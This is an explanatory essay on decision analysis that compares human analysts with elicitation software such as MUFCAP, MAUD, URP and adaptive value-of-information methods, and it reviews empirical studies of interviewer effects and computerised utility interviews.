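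The analyst asks for the same number in several ways and uses any inconsistency to find out whether the model leaves something out or the client has misjudged a value. *Decision Analysis: Engineering Science or Clinical Art?* (Buede, 1979) calls this "triangulation".

With the British job seeker, the analyst might begin with swing weights: "Imagine a job that pays £30,000 with a 100-minute commute. Would you rather raise the pay to £50,000 or cut the commute to 20 minutes?" The job seeker would rather have the money. "If that improvement is worth 100, what is the shorter commute worth?" the analyst asks. The job seeker says 50, which gives weights of 2/3 for salary and 1/3 for the commute.

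Later, the analyst asks a trade-off question about what salary would make a job with 90 minutes of travel exactly as good as job B, which pays £40,000 and has 30 minutes of travel. The job seeker says £50,000, which gives the same weights as before, 0.6 and 0.4.

An extra hour of travel is equivalent to losing £7,500 a year under the first pair of weights and £10,000 under the second. Job A pays £8,000 more than job B but requires an extra hour of travel, so the first pair favours A and the second favours B.

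The analyst asks the job seeker about the conflict: "Your first answer means £47,500 would make up for the longer journey. Your second means it would take £50,000. Which is closer?" The job seeker thinks about it and says, "£47,500, if it's only the travelling. But job B is near my mother, and she's ill." The trade-off question had mentioned job B, so the £50,000 included the value of being able to visit her.

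The analyst and the job seeker add closeness to the job seeker's mother as a third attribute, and the analyst repeats the trade-off question without naming a job. This time the job seeker answers £47,500. On pay and commuting alone, job A is now better by £500 a year, but the job seeker is sure that being near the mother is worth more than that, so job B is better overall.

A program could have found the same contradiction and averaged the two answers to get £48,750, which also puts B ahead. But the model would treat part of the value of visiting the mother as a dislike of commuting, and would add the same value to any job with a short commute, even one far from her.

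### How much each number matters

Once the model has ranked the options, the analyst varies the scores and weights to see whether the ranking changes. Morton considers this an essential part of the work, because no right answer exists when objectives conflict and the model is there to help people explore the decision. His example has five houses:

| | Cost | Closeness to centre | Character | Size | Weighted total |
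|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.50 | |
| House 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 148.5 |
| House 2 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 67 | 173 |
| House 3 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 145 |
| House 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| House 5 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 67 | 143 |

House 2 wins, and would win with any closeness weight between 0.45 and 1.67. Below that range House 3 wins, and above it House 1 does. So if the buyer answers 0.7 to one question about closeness and 0.9 to another, the analyst doesn't need to resolve the difference. The job seeker's two answers did need resolving, because job A overtakes job B at a salary weight of about 0.65, which lies between those answers.

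This also helps an analyst decide when to stop asking. *Preference Programming* covers methods that work with incomplete answers, such as a range for a weight instead of a single number, and argues that they can do better than a conventional analysis when eliciting preferences is expensive.

### Engineering science and clinical art

Buede described two extremes in how analysts see their work. Those who treat decision analysis as an engineering science build a mathematical model of how each alternative leads to its outcomes, then use a computer to calculate the best alternative. In one of his examples, analysts from the research institute SRI and Mexican engineers spent about a year building a model of Mexico's electricity system. It combined submodels of finance, energy prices, technology and demand to help decide what power plants to install and where. On this view, the analyst's main contribution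 is a realistic model, and the client's preferences are one of its inputs.

Analysts who treat the work as a clinical art keep the model simple and use it to structure a discussion between the decision maker and their advisers. Buede describes a company that had already designed a new factory. The analysts divided the design into 20 parts and asked what a more advanced and a less advanced version of each would cost and achieve. Many of the resulting options had occurred to individual members of the design team, but the decision makers had never discussed them openly.

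The analysts wanted to express all the benefits in dollars. The decision maker objected because, in his experience, people would then count only the savings in operating costs, so the analysts used a scale from 0 to 100 instead. When they found factory designs better than the original, he called the comparison unfair because the original designers hadn't known about some of the new options. The analysts let him add the options he would have included to the original design. They still found better designs, and he agreed after examining them.

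According to Buede, analysts spend 30–50% of their time with the client's team in an engineering analysis and about 80% in a clinical one. He thought the engineering approach suited a decision maker with full authority, some trust in models, and a problem that established theory could describe. The clinical approach suited organisations in which a recommendation has to pass through several levels of management, or in which experienced staff understand the problem better than any theory does. It was also better for deadlines of weeks or months, as with the factory, where each month's delay cost the company $5 million.

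These are a practitioner's estimates, and Buede doesn't compare how well the two kinds of decision turned out. He also wrote the report for Decisions and Designs, a consultancy whose analysts had done some of the clinical work he describes. But the distinction greatly affects how much of the analyst's work software could replace. If the analyst mainly supplies a model, a program that asks clear questions and calculates correctly could do much of the interviewing. If clients benefit mostly from the insight they gain by taking part, as Buede believed, the same program could give a good recommendation but leave out most of what the analyst contributes.

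### What a rule can cover

Analysts' work divides roughly into tasks that someone could write down as rules and tasks that need judgement, but most tasks have a part of each:

| Function | What a rule can cover | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Order and wording of the questions | Rephrasing a question for a particular person |
| Computing | Scores, weights, totals and tipping points | Very little, once the model is fixed |
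| Checking consistency | Finding answers that conflict | Finding out why they conflict |
| Noticing misunderstanding | Flagging answers that are too quick or illogical | Telling confusion from an unusual opinion |
| Reframing | Prompting for objectives that are missing | Realising that a commute stands for visits to a parent |
| Deciding when to stop | Stopping when no plausible weight changes the choice | Telling whether the person accepts the result or is just tired |

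In Steward's interview, the interviewer builds a scale from the patient's words and must then use it to ask how the patient would rate their own health. The answer matters less than whether the patient finds the question sensible. If they don't, the interviewer has misunderstood the scale, and the two can correct it together. A program could ask the same question, but it would depend on the patient to notice the mistake.

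### Measured interviewer effects

A decision analysis usually has one analyst and one client, which makes it hard to separate the analyst's influence from the client's preferences. Health economists have better data because they send teams of interviewers to ask hundreds of people the same questions.

Many of these studies use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The newer version has five levels for each, which gives 3,125 possible health states. Interviewers value some of these states with a time trade-off, asking people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. An answer of seven years gives that state a value of 0.7. A value of 0 means the state is as bad as being dead, and the method also allows negative values. Before the real questions, the interviewer takes the person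 through a practice example about life in a wheelchair.

Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017), in *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, studied 1,296 interviews by 20 interviewers in five Chinese cities. At least once, 44% of respondents gave a worse health state a higher value than a better one. One interviewer's respondents had about seven times the relative risk of severe inconsistency of those who saw an average interviewer, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.9 to 28. Inconsistency fell as interviewers gained experience, and slight inconsistency was less common when interviewers had spent longer on the wheelchair example used to explain the task.

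The last result gives some support to Anderson and Clemen's idea of practising first, but people who paid more attention may simply have spent longer on the example. The comparison between interviewers has a similar weakness, since they worked in different cities with different people. Most of the 20 interviewers did not differ clearly from the average interviewer. The study measured whether answers were consistent, which doesn't show whether the interviewers changed how people valued health overall.

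There is some evidence that training and feedback can improve interviewers' work. Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Employing quality control and feedback to the EQ-5D-5L valuation protocol*, report that an Indonesian team discarded its first 98 interviews because so many had failed a quality check. The check flagged an interview if, for example, the wheelchair example took less than three minutes or all ten trade-offs together took less than five. After a day of retraining, followed by regular feedback, the share of flagged interviews fell from 59.2% to 3.6%.

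Most of that improvement shows only that interviewers followed the protocol more closely, but the values changed too. After the retraining, the share of health states given a value of exactly 0 fell from 28.1% to 3.9%. The two groups contained different people, and interviewers knew that their supervisor was counting zeros, so we can't tell how much of the change made the values more accurate. Still, a drop that large suggests that many of the early zeros came from how the interviewers ran the task.

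*Health state utilities for beta-thalassemia*, a study with five interviewers and 200 interviews, found much less variation. The interviewers had similar distributions of values below 0, which the paper cites as a sign that they had no substantial effect. However, the average values from two of the five differed appreciably from the overall average of 0.60. Overall, the evidence suggests that trained interviewers often get similar answers, but that a poorly trained team or one weak interviewer can distort the results.

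Purba and colleagues also asked the interviewers what had gone wrong, and many of their answers described problems that a timer wouldn't detect. Some respondents believed that every word they spoke was a prayer, so they would not say that they preferred immediate death to a bad state of health. One woman chose death but changed her answer after seeing her young daughter's shocked reaction.

Interviewers rephrased questions, gave concrete examples and explained to religious respondents that they were being asked for an opinion, not a prayer. One interviewer reported that a respondent gave "appropriate answers" after this explanation. The interviewer may have cleared up a misunderstanding or persuaded the man to set aside a belief that affected what he valued. Interviewers have to judge which has happened, and they may be wrong.

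### Time, distress and influence

Expert interviews take a lot of time and training even when they go well. A Norwegian EQ-5D study, *Completing the time trade-off with respondents who are older, in poorer health or with an immigrant background*, used 13 trained interviewers and set aside at least 90 minutes for each interview. In a Romanian study, *EQ-5D-5L: a value set for Romania*, researchers trained interviewers for two days, lost five of them early on and had to run a second course to recruit more. An analyst who builds a new model for each client needs much more training than these interviewers, who follow a script.

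In medicine, such experts were so scarce that few patients saw one. Steward reports that a member of a well-known clinical decision group at the New England Medical Center had assessed individual patients' utilities only a few dozen times, about twice a year. Each assessment took two hours and usually left the patient in tears, since it meant thinking in detail about death and disability. If the possible outcomes or the patient's outlook later changed, the analyst had to start again. This is one clinician's account, but it helps explain why doctors seldom used decision analysis with individual patients.

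Distress can also change the answers. In *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, Bursztajn and Hamm (1982) expected fear and denial to make recently diagnosed patients more or less willing to take risks than they would otherwise be, and to make some forget their families' interests. They also noted that a patient with a moral rule against suicide might refuse any gamble with a 50% chance of immediate death, which a standard calculation would treat as a strong dislike of risk. They recommended borrowing from the psychiatric interview, in which a supportive relationship helps the patient feel secure enough to express considered values. If they are right, a cheaper interview with less human contact could lead to worse answers from the patients who most need help.

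Analysts can also bias the answers, even with a suggestion meant to help. To find the salary whose value is halfway between those of £30,000 and £50,000, an analyst might start by asking "Is it £35,000?" or "Is it £45,000?" In an experiment with 320 people, *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* found that the starting point could change both the value function and the overall value of the options. A written script can at least fix or vary the starting point, which is harder to guarantee when an analyst improvises. Steward thought his own interview was systematic enough for a program to conduct, which would let patients repeat it whenever their outlook changed.

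## Programs that assist the analyst and programs that replace the analyst

Software took over the analyst's work piece by piece, beginning with the arithmetic, as three programs from 1975 to 1985 show. MUFCAP did the calculations for an analyst who asked the questions, MAUD asked the questions itself, and URP worked out which formula suited the preferences a user described. With all three, people still had to define the problem and decide which options to consider.

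### MUFCAP: calculations for the analyst

Keeney and Sicherman describe their program MUFCAP in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives* (1975). They wrote it partly because analysts who calculated by hand had to ask their clients needlessly hard questions.

The trouble comes from utility functions in which the attributes interact. MUFCAP can add up the utilities of separate attributes, but it can also use a multiplicative form:

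1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂)…(1 + kkₙuₙ)

Here uᵢ is the utility of attribute i on a scale from 0 to 1. The scaling constant kᵢ is the utility of an option that is best on attribute i and worst on every other attribute. The constant k follows from the kᵢ.

Suppose the job seeker's scaling constants are 0.5 for salary and 0.3 for the commute. They add up to only 0.8, but a job that is best on both must have a utility of 1. Setting every utility to 1 gives 1 + k = (1 + 0.5k)(1 + 0.3k), so k is 4/3 and the formula becomes:

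utility = 0.5 × salary + 0.3 × commute + 0.2 × salary × commute

The last term adds the missing 0.2, so a high salary is worth more when the commute is short. If the constants add up to more than 1, the last term is negative and each attribute partly makes up for a lack of the other.

With two attributes, an analyst can find k in a minute with pencil and paper. With the six attributes of Keeney's Mexico City airport study, finding k means solving a fifth-degree equation. Analysts therefore preferred questions whose answers gave the constants directly. For example, they could ask the client to compare two options. One was an airport that was certain to have the lowest cost but was worst on the other five attributes. The other was a gamble with probability *p* of an airport that was best on all six, and otherwise one that was worst on all six. The *p* that makes the two options equally attractive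 is the constant for cost. The answer is easy to use in the calculation, but the question is very hard because the client has to imagine six extreme results at once.

A computer can solve the harder equations, so the analyst can ask about two attributes at a time and avoid the extremes. MUFCAP has about two dozen commands, including these:

| Command | What the user enters | What the program returns |
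|---|---|---|
| INPUT | Names and ranges of the attributes | A first model with straight-line utilities and equal constants |
| LOTTERY | A gamble on one attribute | The certain amount that is worth the same |
| INDIF2 | Two pairs of equally good options, differing on two attributes | The ratio of the two scaling constants |
| IMAP | One combination of two attributes | Other combinations that should be equally good |
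| EVAL | The names of some alternatives | Their expected utilities |
| GRAD | An alternative | The improvements that would raise its utility fastest |

IMAP lets a client see what an answer implies. Suppose the job seeker considers £40,000 with 30 minutes of travel as good as £47,500 with 90 minutes. If the model is additive with straight-line utilities, IMAP will also list £42,500 with 50 minutes and £45,000 with 70 minutes as equally good. If the job seeker disagrees with one of these, the analyst can correct the model straight away.

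The user of MUFCAP has to supply the attributes, their ranges, the alternatives and the probabilities. The program has no command for testing whether the attributes are independent, although both of its formulas require some form of independence. Keeney and Sicherman listed such a routine among the improvements they wanted. The program also assumes that the uncertainties are unrelated, so it would treat an airport's cost and the number of people it displaced as separate risks, even if a larger site would increase both.

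To demonstrate the program, Keeney and Sicherman described how it could have helped with the Mexico City study. The original analysis had needed special software, and changing the shape of a utility function meant reprogramming it. With MUFCAP, an analyst could have changed the shapes, added air pollution as a seventh attribute, or stored the preferences of several officials and compared their rankings. This is a convincing case that a support system is convenient, but Keeney and Sicherman did not repeat the interviews to see whether easier questions produced different preferences.

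### MAUD: an interview without an analyst

In *MAUD*, Humphreys and Wisudha (1981) describe a program that deals with the client "without using a decision analyst or technician as an intermediary". They developed it at Brunel University for the US Army Research Institute, and it ran on an IBM 5110 desktop computer. Their manual includes a session with Frances, a campaign planner at an advertising agency who had to choose one of four trial cola adverts: *Party*, *Bermuda*, *Hair* and *Fish and Chip Shop*.

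MAUD starts from the options instead of a list of attributes. It shows three of them and prompts the user to say whether one differs from the other two in a way that matters, much as Steward did with his patients. Frances said that *Party* showed a "pickup situation" and the other two showed "established couples". These phrases became the ends of a scale from 1 to 9. She rated all four adverts on it and then gave 2 as the ideal position.

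The program scores each advert by its distance from the ideal, giving 1 to the nearest and 0 to the furthest. *Fish and Chip Shop* had the ideal rating of 2 and scored 1. *Bermuda* had a rating of 6 and scored 0. *Party* had a rating of 1, which was a quarter as far from the ideal as *Bermuda*'s, and scored 0.75.

Frances also discovered a faulty scale when MAUD asked for her ideal position on it. She had proposed the scale, which ran from "different slogan" to "different form of jingle", and had rated all the adverts on it before she realised that the two ends weren't opposites. She cancelled the scale, and the program went back to showing her groups of three.

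MAUD also checks for attributes that may be the same thing under two names. Humphreys and Wisudha give the example of a buyer who rates four cars on speed, comfort, cost and the size of the hole they would make in the buyer's bank account. The faster cars are also more comfortable because manufacturers design them that way, but speed and comfort are still different benefits. Cost and the hole in the bank account also go together, and keeping both would count the price twice. The ratings look much the same in either case, so MAUD asks the user whether the two scales mean similar things.

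Frances had to answer this question twice. The first time, she said that excitement and an uninterrupted slogan were different, and MAUD kept both. The second time, she agreed that "more exciting" and "lots of action" meant much the same, and replaced them with "involving". MAUD could find the matching patterns by rule, but it relied on Frances to interpret them.

MAUD finds the weights by offering gambles. In the first, Frances chose between an advert that was certain to be best on jokes but worst on the pickup theme, and a gamble with a 90% chance of an advert that was best on both and a 10% chance of one that was worst on both. She chose the gamble, so MAUD lowered the 90% in steps until she switched to the certain advert at 70%. The weights MAUD printed imply a break-even point of 75%, which means that jokes have 75% of the combined weight and count three times as much as the pickup theme.

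Three more gambles gave the rest of the weights in this table, which also shows the totals if all five attributes had counted equally:

| | Weight | *Party* | *Fish and Chip Shop* | *Hair* | *Bermuda* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involving | 0.448 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Appeals to boys and girls | 0.367 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Better jokes | 0.079 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Uninterrupted slogan | 0.079 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
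| Pickup situation | 0.026 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total with MAUD's weights | | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Total with equal weights | | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

*Party* wins easily in both cases, so the gambles made no difference to the recommendation. Frances had the option in MAUD to treat the attributes as equally important, but she declined it. An analyst who checked how much the weights mattered could have told her she didn't need to answer the gamble questions.

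The weights are also not precise to three decimal places. In the gamble that compared "involving" with jokes, Frances switched her choice at a probability somewhere between 90% and 80%, so "involving" could count from four to nine times as much as jokes.

MAUD asks just enough questions to calculate the weights. For five attributes it needs four ratios, which it gets from four gambles, so no answer about weights can contradict another. The job seeker's sick mother came up only because two answers conflicted, a conflict MAUD would not have produced. But MAUD's opening question might have brought up the mother sooner, since living near her is an obvious way one job differs from two others.

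Humphreys and Wisudha write that nobody needs an analyst to operate MAUD, but that one would help to explain its reasoning and results. When MAUD is used as they recommend, the analyst and the client agree on the options and the goal before the session, and the analyst may go through the program's printed log with the client afterwards. Elicitation with MAUD is fully automated only if the user skips both conversations.

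### URP: reasoning about the form of the model

Keeney and Sicherman's program needs numbers before it can compare anything. In his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Reasoning About Preference Models*, Wellman (1985) investigated how much a program could infer from general statements about preferences. His program, URP (Utility Reasoning Package), accepts statements such as "more years of life are better" and works out what follows from them.

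Wellman tested it on a 72-year-old man with a dangerous swelling of the aorta. Surgery could repair the swelling, but he also had heart disease and narrowed arteries to the brain, which increased the risk of dying or having a stroke during the operation. Doctors had compared seven plans. His life expectancy ranged from 2.7 years with no repair to 7.4 years if doctors tested for both other conditions, and treated them where necessary, before the repair.

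Ranking the plans by life expectancy assumes that the patient is neutral about risk, and so would be equally happy with five years for certain or a coin toss between ten years and immediate death. Wellman replaced this assumption with a weaker one, that more life is better. One plan then beats another if it gives at least as good a chance of surviving to every point in time, and a better chance of surviving to some. This test, called first-order stochastic dominance, eliminated four of the seven plans without any numerical questions about the patient's preferences.

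Two of the remaining plans dealt with his heart before the aorta. The third was to do nothing. It had by far the lowest life expectancy but no risk of dying in surgery, so it could suit a patient with an extreme fear of early death. Wellman thought it would be fairly easy to find out whether this patient had such a fear, and in most cases the answer would rule out doing nothing.

URP can also choose a formula when there are several attributes. In the same case, Wellman added disabling stroke, the suffering caused by each of two operations, and cost. He then told the program that preferences among gambles on any four of the five attributes did not depend on the level of the fifth. URP concluded that the multiplicative formula was valid. An analyst could then use MUFCAP to find the constants.

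Wellman also favored stating such assumptions openly because, he argued, any program that makes decisions has preferences built into it, even if its designers never wrote them down. For example, the only objective of MYCIN, an early medical expert system, was to choose drugs that covered all the likely infecting organisms. If a program's assumptions about preferences are explicit, a user can question them, or withdraw one and see whether the recommendation changes.

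URP could not replace an analyst. It could not elicit numerical preferences, and Wellman himself called it "user-hostile". Its users had to understand terms such as utility independence. They also had to choose the attributes, which Wellman considered a large part of an analyst's expertise. He was not optimistic about automating that choice, because it takes knowledge of the world that a general-purpose program lacks.

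### What experiments compared the programs with

The most direct way to test whether a program can replace an analyst is to give similar clients to each. Richard John, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards compared computer and analyst in 1983. Most other experiments compared programs with unaided judgement, other programs or a shorter questionnaire.

In *Empirical Evaluation of a Decision-Analytic Aid*, Christen and Samet (1980) gave 24 experienced naval intelligence analysts two fictional crises. The analysts read five reports on each crisis, and after each report they judged whether the enemy would attack and recommended one of four responses. Twelve analysts used OPINT, a program that combines estimates of probability and utility, and the other twelve worked without it.

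OPINT's users made significantly more correct decisions when the enemy was going to attack, but not when it wasn't. The program recommended 33% more correct decisions than its users chose, which Christen and Samet took as a sign that designers needed to build users' confidence.

We can't tell from this whether OPINT represented its users' values well, because a decision counted as correct if it suited what the enemy was planning. An officer who thinks an attack unlikely and preparations very costly may be right to wait, given those beliefs and values, and still be caught by surprise. Users who rejected the program's advice may have distrusted sound calculations, or they may have realised that the numbers they had entered left something out, and an analyst could have asked them which it was.

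People can also follow a program against their own intuition. *An empirical comparison of utility assessment programs* (Kimbrough and Weber, 1994) compared four programs and found that participants did this to some degree, though more with some programs than with others. Participants seemed readier to accept results from programs that showed them their inconsistencies and made them revise their answers, and from programs with a direct-manipulation interface, in which users adjust objects on the screen.

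Revising inconsistent answers may help people understand their preferences better and accept the result for that reason, but it may also make them feel committed to an answer they have worked hard on. The job seeker could have removed the conflict between £47,500 and £50,000 by changing either number, without mentioning the mother. The effect of the interface is also ambiguous, since moving objects on a screen may prevent mistakes or may just be more persuasive.

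This matters most when no analyst is present, because the user's acceptance is then often the last check on the result. Kimbrough and Weber's findings suggest that acceptance depends partly on the program's design. A designer who measured only acceptance could therefore increase it without making the utility functions more accurate.

### Computer interviews with patients

Medical researchers had a practical reason to automate the interview, because expert interviewers were scarce. *Willingness-to-pay utility assessment* (1997) describes a computer interview that asked 52 healthy volunteers about moderate Gaucher disease, an inherited disorder. The program first taught them how to answer two kinds of question, the standard gamble and questions about how much they would pay for treatment with an uncertain result.

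The volunteers' willingness to pay was fairly stable when the researchers tested them again, with a correlation of 0.796 between the two sets of answers. Of the volunteers, 83% thought the method seemed reasonable for treatment decisions, but only 62% were comfortable using it for their own care. A volunteer who misunderstood the question in the same way both times would also have given similar answers, so the correlation doesn't show that the volunteers understood it. They were also healthy, so the study doesn't show how the program would have worked with frightened patients like those Bursztajn and Hamm had in mind.

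A second study found that a program's search method can change the answer considerably. Lenert, Sherbourne and Reyna (2001), in *Utility Elicitation Using Single-Item Questions Compared with a Computerized Interview*, tested 149 primary care patients with symptoms of depression. The patients answered a standard gamble twice, one or two weeks apart, once as a single open question and once in a computer interview that used a "ping-pong" search, which closes in on the answer by alternating between high and low probabilities.

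A utility of 1.0 in such a gamble means that the patient would accept no risk to be rid of the symptoms. More than 90% of the patients who gave that answer to the single question had a lower utility in the computer interview. The average utility was 0.90 with the single question and 0.80 in the computer interview. The correlation between the two methods was only 0.54, so the results of one accounted for about 29% of the variation in the other.

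Lenert and colleagues concluded that the single question gave answers that were less precise and too high. That is plausible, since someone who sees one open question may refuse any risk without considering how small it could be. But the comparison can't prove it, because neither method gives a patient's true utility. The computer's repeated offers may have helped patients notice that they would accept a small risk, or led some of them to accept one. The study shows that a form with one box is a poor substitute for a longer automated interview if the average matters, but not how either compares with a human interviewer.

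Researchers can get a known answer by teaching people their values before the interview. John and von Winterfeldt, in *Learning and Recovering Additive and Multiplicative Value Functions*, taught participants how to value diamonds and then sent them to a decision analyst, who tried to recover what they had learned. Researchers could send half of such a group to a program instead and compare how well the program and the analyst recover the values. But this would mainly test how well each asks questions and calculates, because the experimenter has already framed the problem.

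### Motivation, and whom the software should help

Many decision programs went unused. In *Issues in the Design and Evaluation of Decision-Analytic Aids*, Adelman, Donnell and colleagues (1984) attribute this to users having to spend time and effort immediately for benefits that are delayed and uncertain. An analysis also takes long enough that people can become bored or discouraged before they finish.

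A good analyst notices this and can stop to review the results, explain something again, suggest a break or offer encouragement. Adelman and Donnell's group considered this at least as basic to the job as technical skill. They thought a technical error was easier to recover from than a loss of motivation. A program of that time couldn't observe the user's mood and had no personal authority to keep the user going.

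They wanted designers to learn from video games such as *Space Invaders*, which people played willingly. They recommended progress charts, frequent feedback and, because senior officials disliked typing, simple controls. They also suggested rewarding users at unpredictable times with puzzles, jokes or a short game, and giving them an alertness score based on how quickly they responded. The score seems a bad idea for questions about values, since supervisors in the Indonesian health survey treated very quick interviews as a warning that something had gone wrong.

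Adelman and colleagues also advised designers to avoid words such as "utility" and "weight" and, if possible, to have the program ask for simple choices without showing what those choices imply. This would make the program easier to use, but the user could not question the assumptions that Wellman wanted programs to make explicit. A human analyst can keep the questions simple and still explain an assumption when it affects the result.

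How much a program should explain depends on who uses it. In *Facilitators, decision makers, DIY users* (1999), Belton and Hodgkin observed that researchers rarely said who would benefit from adding intelligent support to decision software. They asked whether one system could, or even should, serve every kind of user.

When a program finds that two answers imply different weights, a facilitator (an analyst running a meeting) mostly needs to see the conflict quickly and can then discuss it with the group. A decision maker working with an analyst may only need to know which options the conflict affects. People using the program alone need to know what a weight is, why their answers disagree and what they might have left out. They may also need to know that the program is unsuitable for their problem. A display that suits a facilitator would confuse people working alone, and the explanations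 they need would slow down a meeting.

Belton, Hodgkin and Koulouri (2005), in *Intelligent user support for MCDA*, designed two programs for experts and used them in a study of possible futures for a daycare centre for adults with cerebral palsy. The programs display and analyse many people's evaluations on many criteria, so that a facilitator can make sense of them during a workshop, possibly under time pressure. This single case can't show whether the centre made a better decision than it would have without the software. A facilitator who gets a misleading display can ignore it and ask the group what they meant, whereas someone working alone has to recognise the problem without help.

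## Letting an algorithm choose the questions and interpret the answers

Frances, the advertising planner who tried MAUD, answered four gamble questions that made no difference to the result. MAUD asked them because its designers wanted a complete set of weights before it compared any adverts. Later researchers combined the two steps in programs that re-evaluate the decision after every answer, ask only about preferences that could still change the recommendation, and stop when another question would gain too little. Such a program needs a method for choosing the next question and for estimating how reliable each answer is.

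### Starting from what earlier patients wanted

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) worked on prenatal testing in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage, and the one available earlier in pregnancy increases it more. She may then have to decide whether to end the pregnancy. The possible outcomes differ in which test she had, if any, the baby's condition, what she knew about it, whether she lost the pregnancy and whether she later had a successful one. These attributes have 108 combinations, of which more than 70 are realistic.

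In a conventional interview, a woman would answer a series of standard gambles about each outcome, which would take far too long. Clinicians often avoided this by using one utility function for everybody, which led to a recommendation to test all women over 35. But in the model that Chajewska and colleagues used, the best choice depended considerably on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

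Their method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions that a new patient might have. They estimated it from the answers of 51 pregnant women in an earlier study. Chajewska (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, shows how to learn such a distribution from partly elicited utility functions, so even an unfinished interview can contribute. The program then repeats four steps:

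1. It finds the best plan for the patient, using the average of the utilities that are still possible.
2. It estimates how much she would lose, on average, by following this plan instead of the best plan for her own utilities. If the estimate is below a limit set in advance, it recommends the plan and stops.
3. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision from hearing the answer.
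4. It discards every utility function that conflicts with the answer and returns to the first step.

Each question offers a single gamble. For example, the woman might choose between getting a particular outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. If she prefers the certain outcome, its utility is above 0.7. The program doesn't try to find the exact figure, and its next question may be about a different outcome.

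### What a question is worth

The American job seeker's choice is simple enough that we can calculate the value of a question by hand. Job A scored 100 on salary and 33.3 on the commute, while job B scored 40 on salary and 83.3 on the commute. If the salary weight is w, job A leads job B by 110w − 50 points, so the two jobs tie when w is about 0.4545.

Suppose earlier job seekers had weights spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. The average is 0.5, which puts A ahead by 5 points, so without further information the program would recommend A. It could first ask whether w is above some threshold:

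| Threshold | Best job after "yes" | Best job after "no" | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | A | A | 0 |
| 0.60 | A | B, by 0.5 points on average | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | A | B, by 6 points on average | 3.0 |
| 0.4545 | A | B, by 8.5 points on average | 3.3 |

With a threshold of 0.50, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. "Yes" leaves the recommendation unchanged and "no" improves it by an average of 6 points, so the question is worth 3 points. With a threshold of 0.65, the program would recommend A whatever the person said, so the question is worth nothing. Asking also takes effort, which *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), on software that decides when to act for its users, includes in the calculation. If the effort subtracted one point per question for the job seeker, the question at 0.50 would still be worth asking but the question at 0.60 would not.

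Chajewska and colleagues proved that the best threshold is always a point where two plans are equally good, so the program only has to consider those points, which saves a lot of computation. But in the job example, asking whether w is above 0.4545 is the same as asking "Would you take A or B?", and a person who could answer that confidently wouldn't need the program. The method is more useful when the options have many parts, because a patient can then judge one outcome at a time without comparing whole treatment plans.

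The calculation covers only the next question, because covering every possible sequence of questions would take too long. It can therefore undervalue a question that would become useful only after a second answer.

### How few questions were enough

Chajewska and colleagues estimated the prior from four-fifths of the 51 women and tested the program on the rest, then repeated this until every woman had been in the test group. With a fairly loose stopping limit, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. A stricter limit raised the average to between 5.9 and 9.0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 with the loose limit and 0.001 to 0.015 with the strict one.

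Those are very few questions for a problem with more than 70 outcomes. The program also usually overestimated the remaining loss, which made it unlikely to stop too early. But the largest loss with the loose limit was 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. Even when the average loss is small, the program can give a few women bad advice. Women with unusual preferences face the greatest risk, because a program that relies on a prior based on other patients is unlikely to ask about what makes them different.

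The test used the women's recorded utility functions in place of live answers, so it shows how well the program would do with someone who never misunderstood a question or changed her mind. Chajewska and colleagues expected real patients to find the questions easy, because most of the questions were far from the patient's point of indifference. The average distance from that point was 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second and 0.13 for the third. Over 20 questions it was 0.21, so most later questions were likely to be harder than the first.

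The recorded functions had also come from people answering elicitation questions. If those earlier interviews had made patients seem more cautious than they were, the new program would start by overestimating new patients' caution.

### Minimax regret

When there is no data on earlier people, or the new person is too unlike them, a program can instead use minimax regret, which needs only a range of possible utilities. Computer scientists Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier cover this method in their survey of utility elicitation. The regret of an option is how much the person would lose by taking it instead of the best one. The program finds each option's largest possible regret within that range and recommends the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

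If the job seeker's salary weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, job A at worst scores 17 points below job B, when the weight is 0.3. Job B at worst scores 27 points below job A, when the weight is 0.7. The program therefore recommends A for now. Its next question might be, "Imagine a job that pays $50,000 with a 70-minute commute. Would you rather raise the pay to $60,000 than cut the commute to 10 minutes?" A yes would mean that the full salary swing is worth more to the job seeker than the full commute swing, so the salary weight is above 0.5.

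| What the program knows | Worst loss with A | Worst loss with B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| w is between 0.3 and 0.7 | 17 | 27 | A |
| "No", so w is at most 0.5 | 17 | 5 | B |
| "Yes", so w is at least 0.5 | 0 | 27 | A |

If the answer is "yes", job A is best for every weight still possible, so the program can stop. If the answer is "no", job B could still be the wrong choice, but by at most 5 points. The program can then ask another question or stop despite that risk.

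A worst-case guarantee appeals to someone making a serious decision once. But the method ignores how likely each weight is, so it can give odd advice. If w were almost certainly about 0.35 but could conceivably be 0.7, the program would still recommend A at the start, although B is almost certainly better. A program with a good prior would recommend B.

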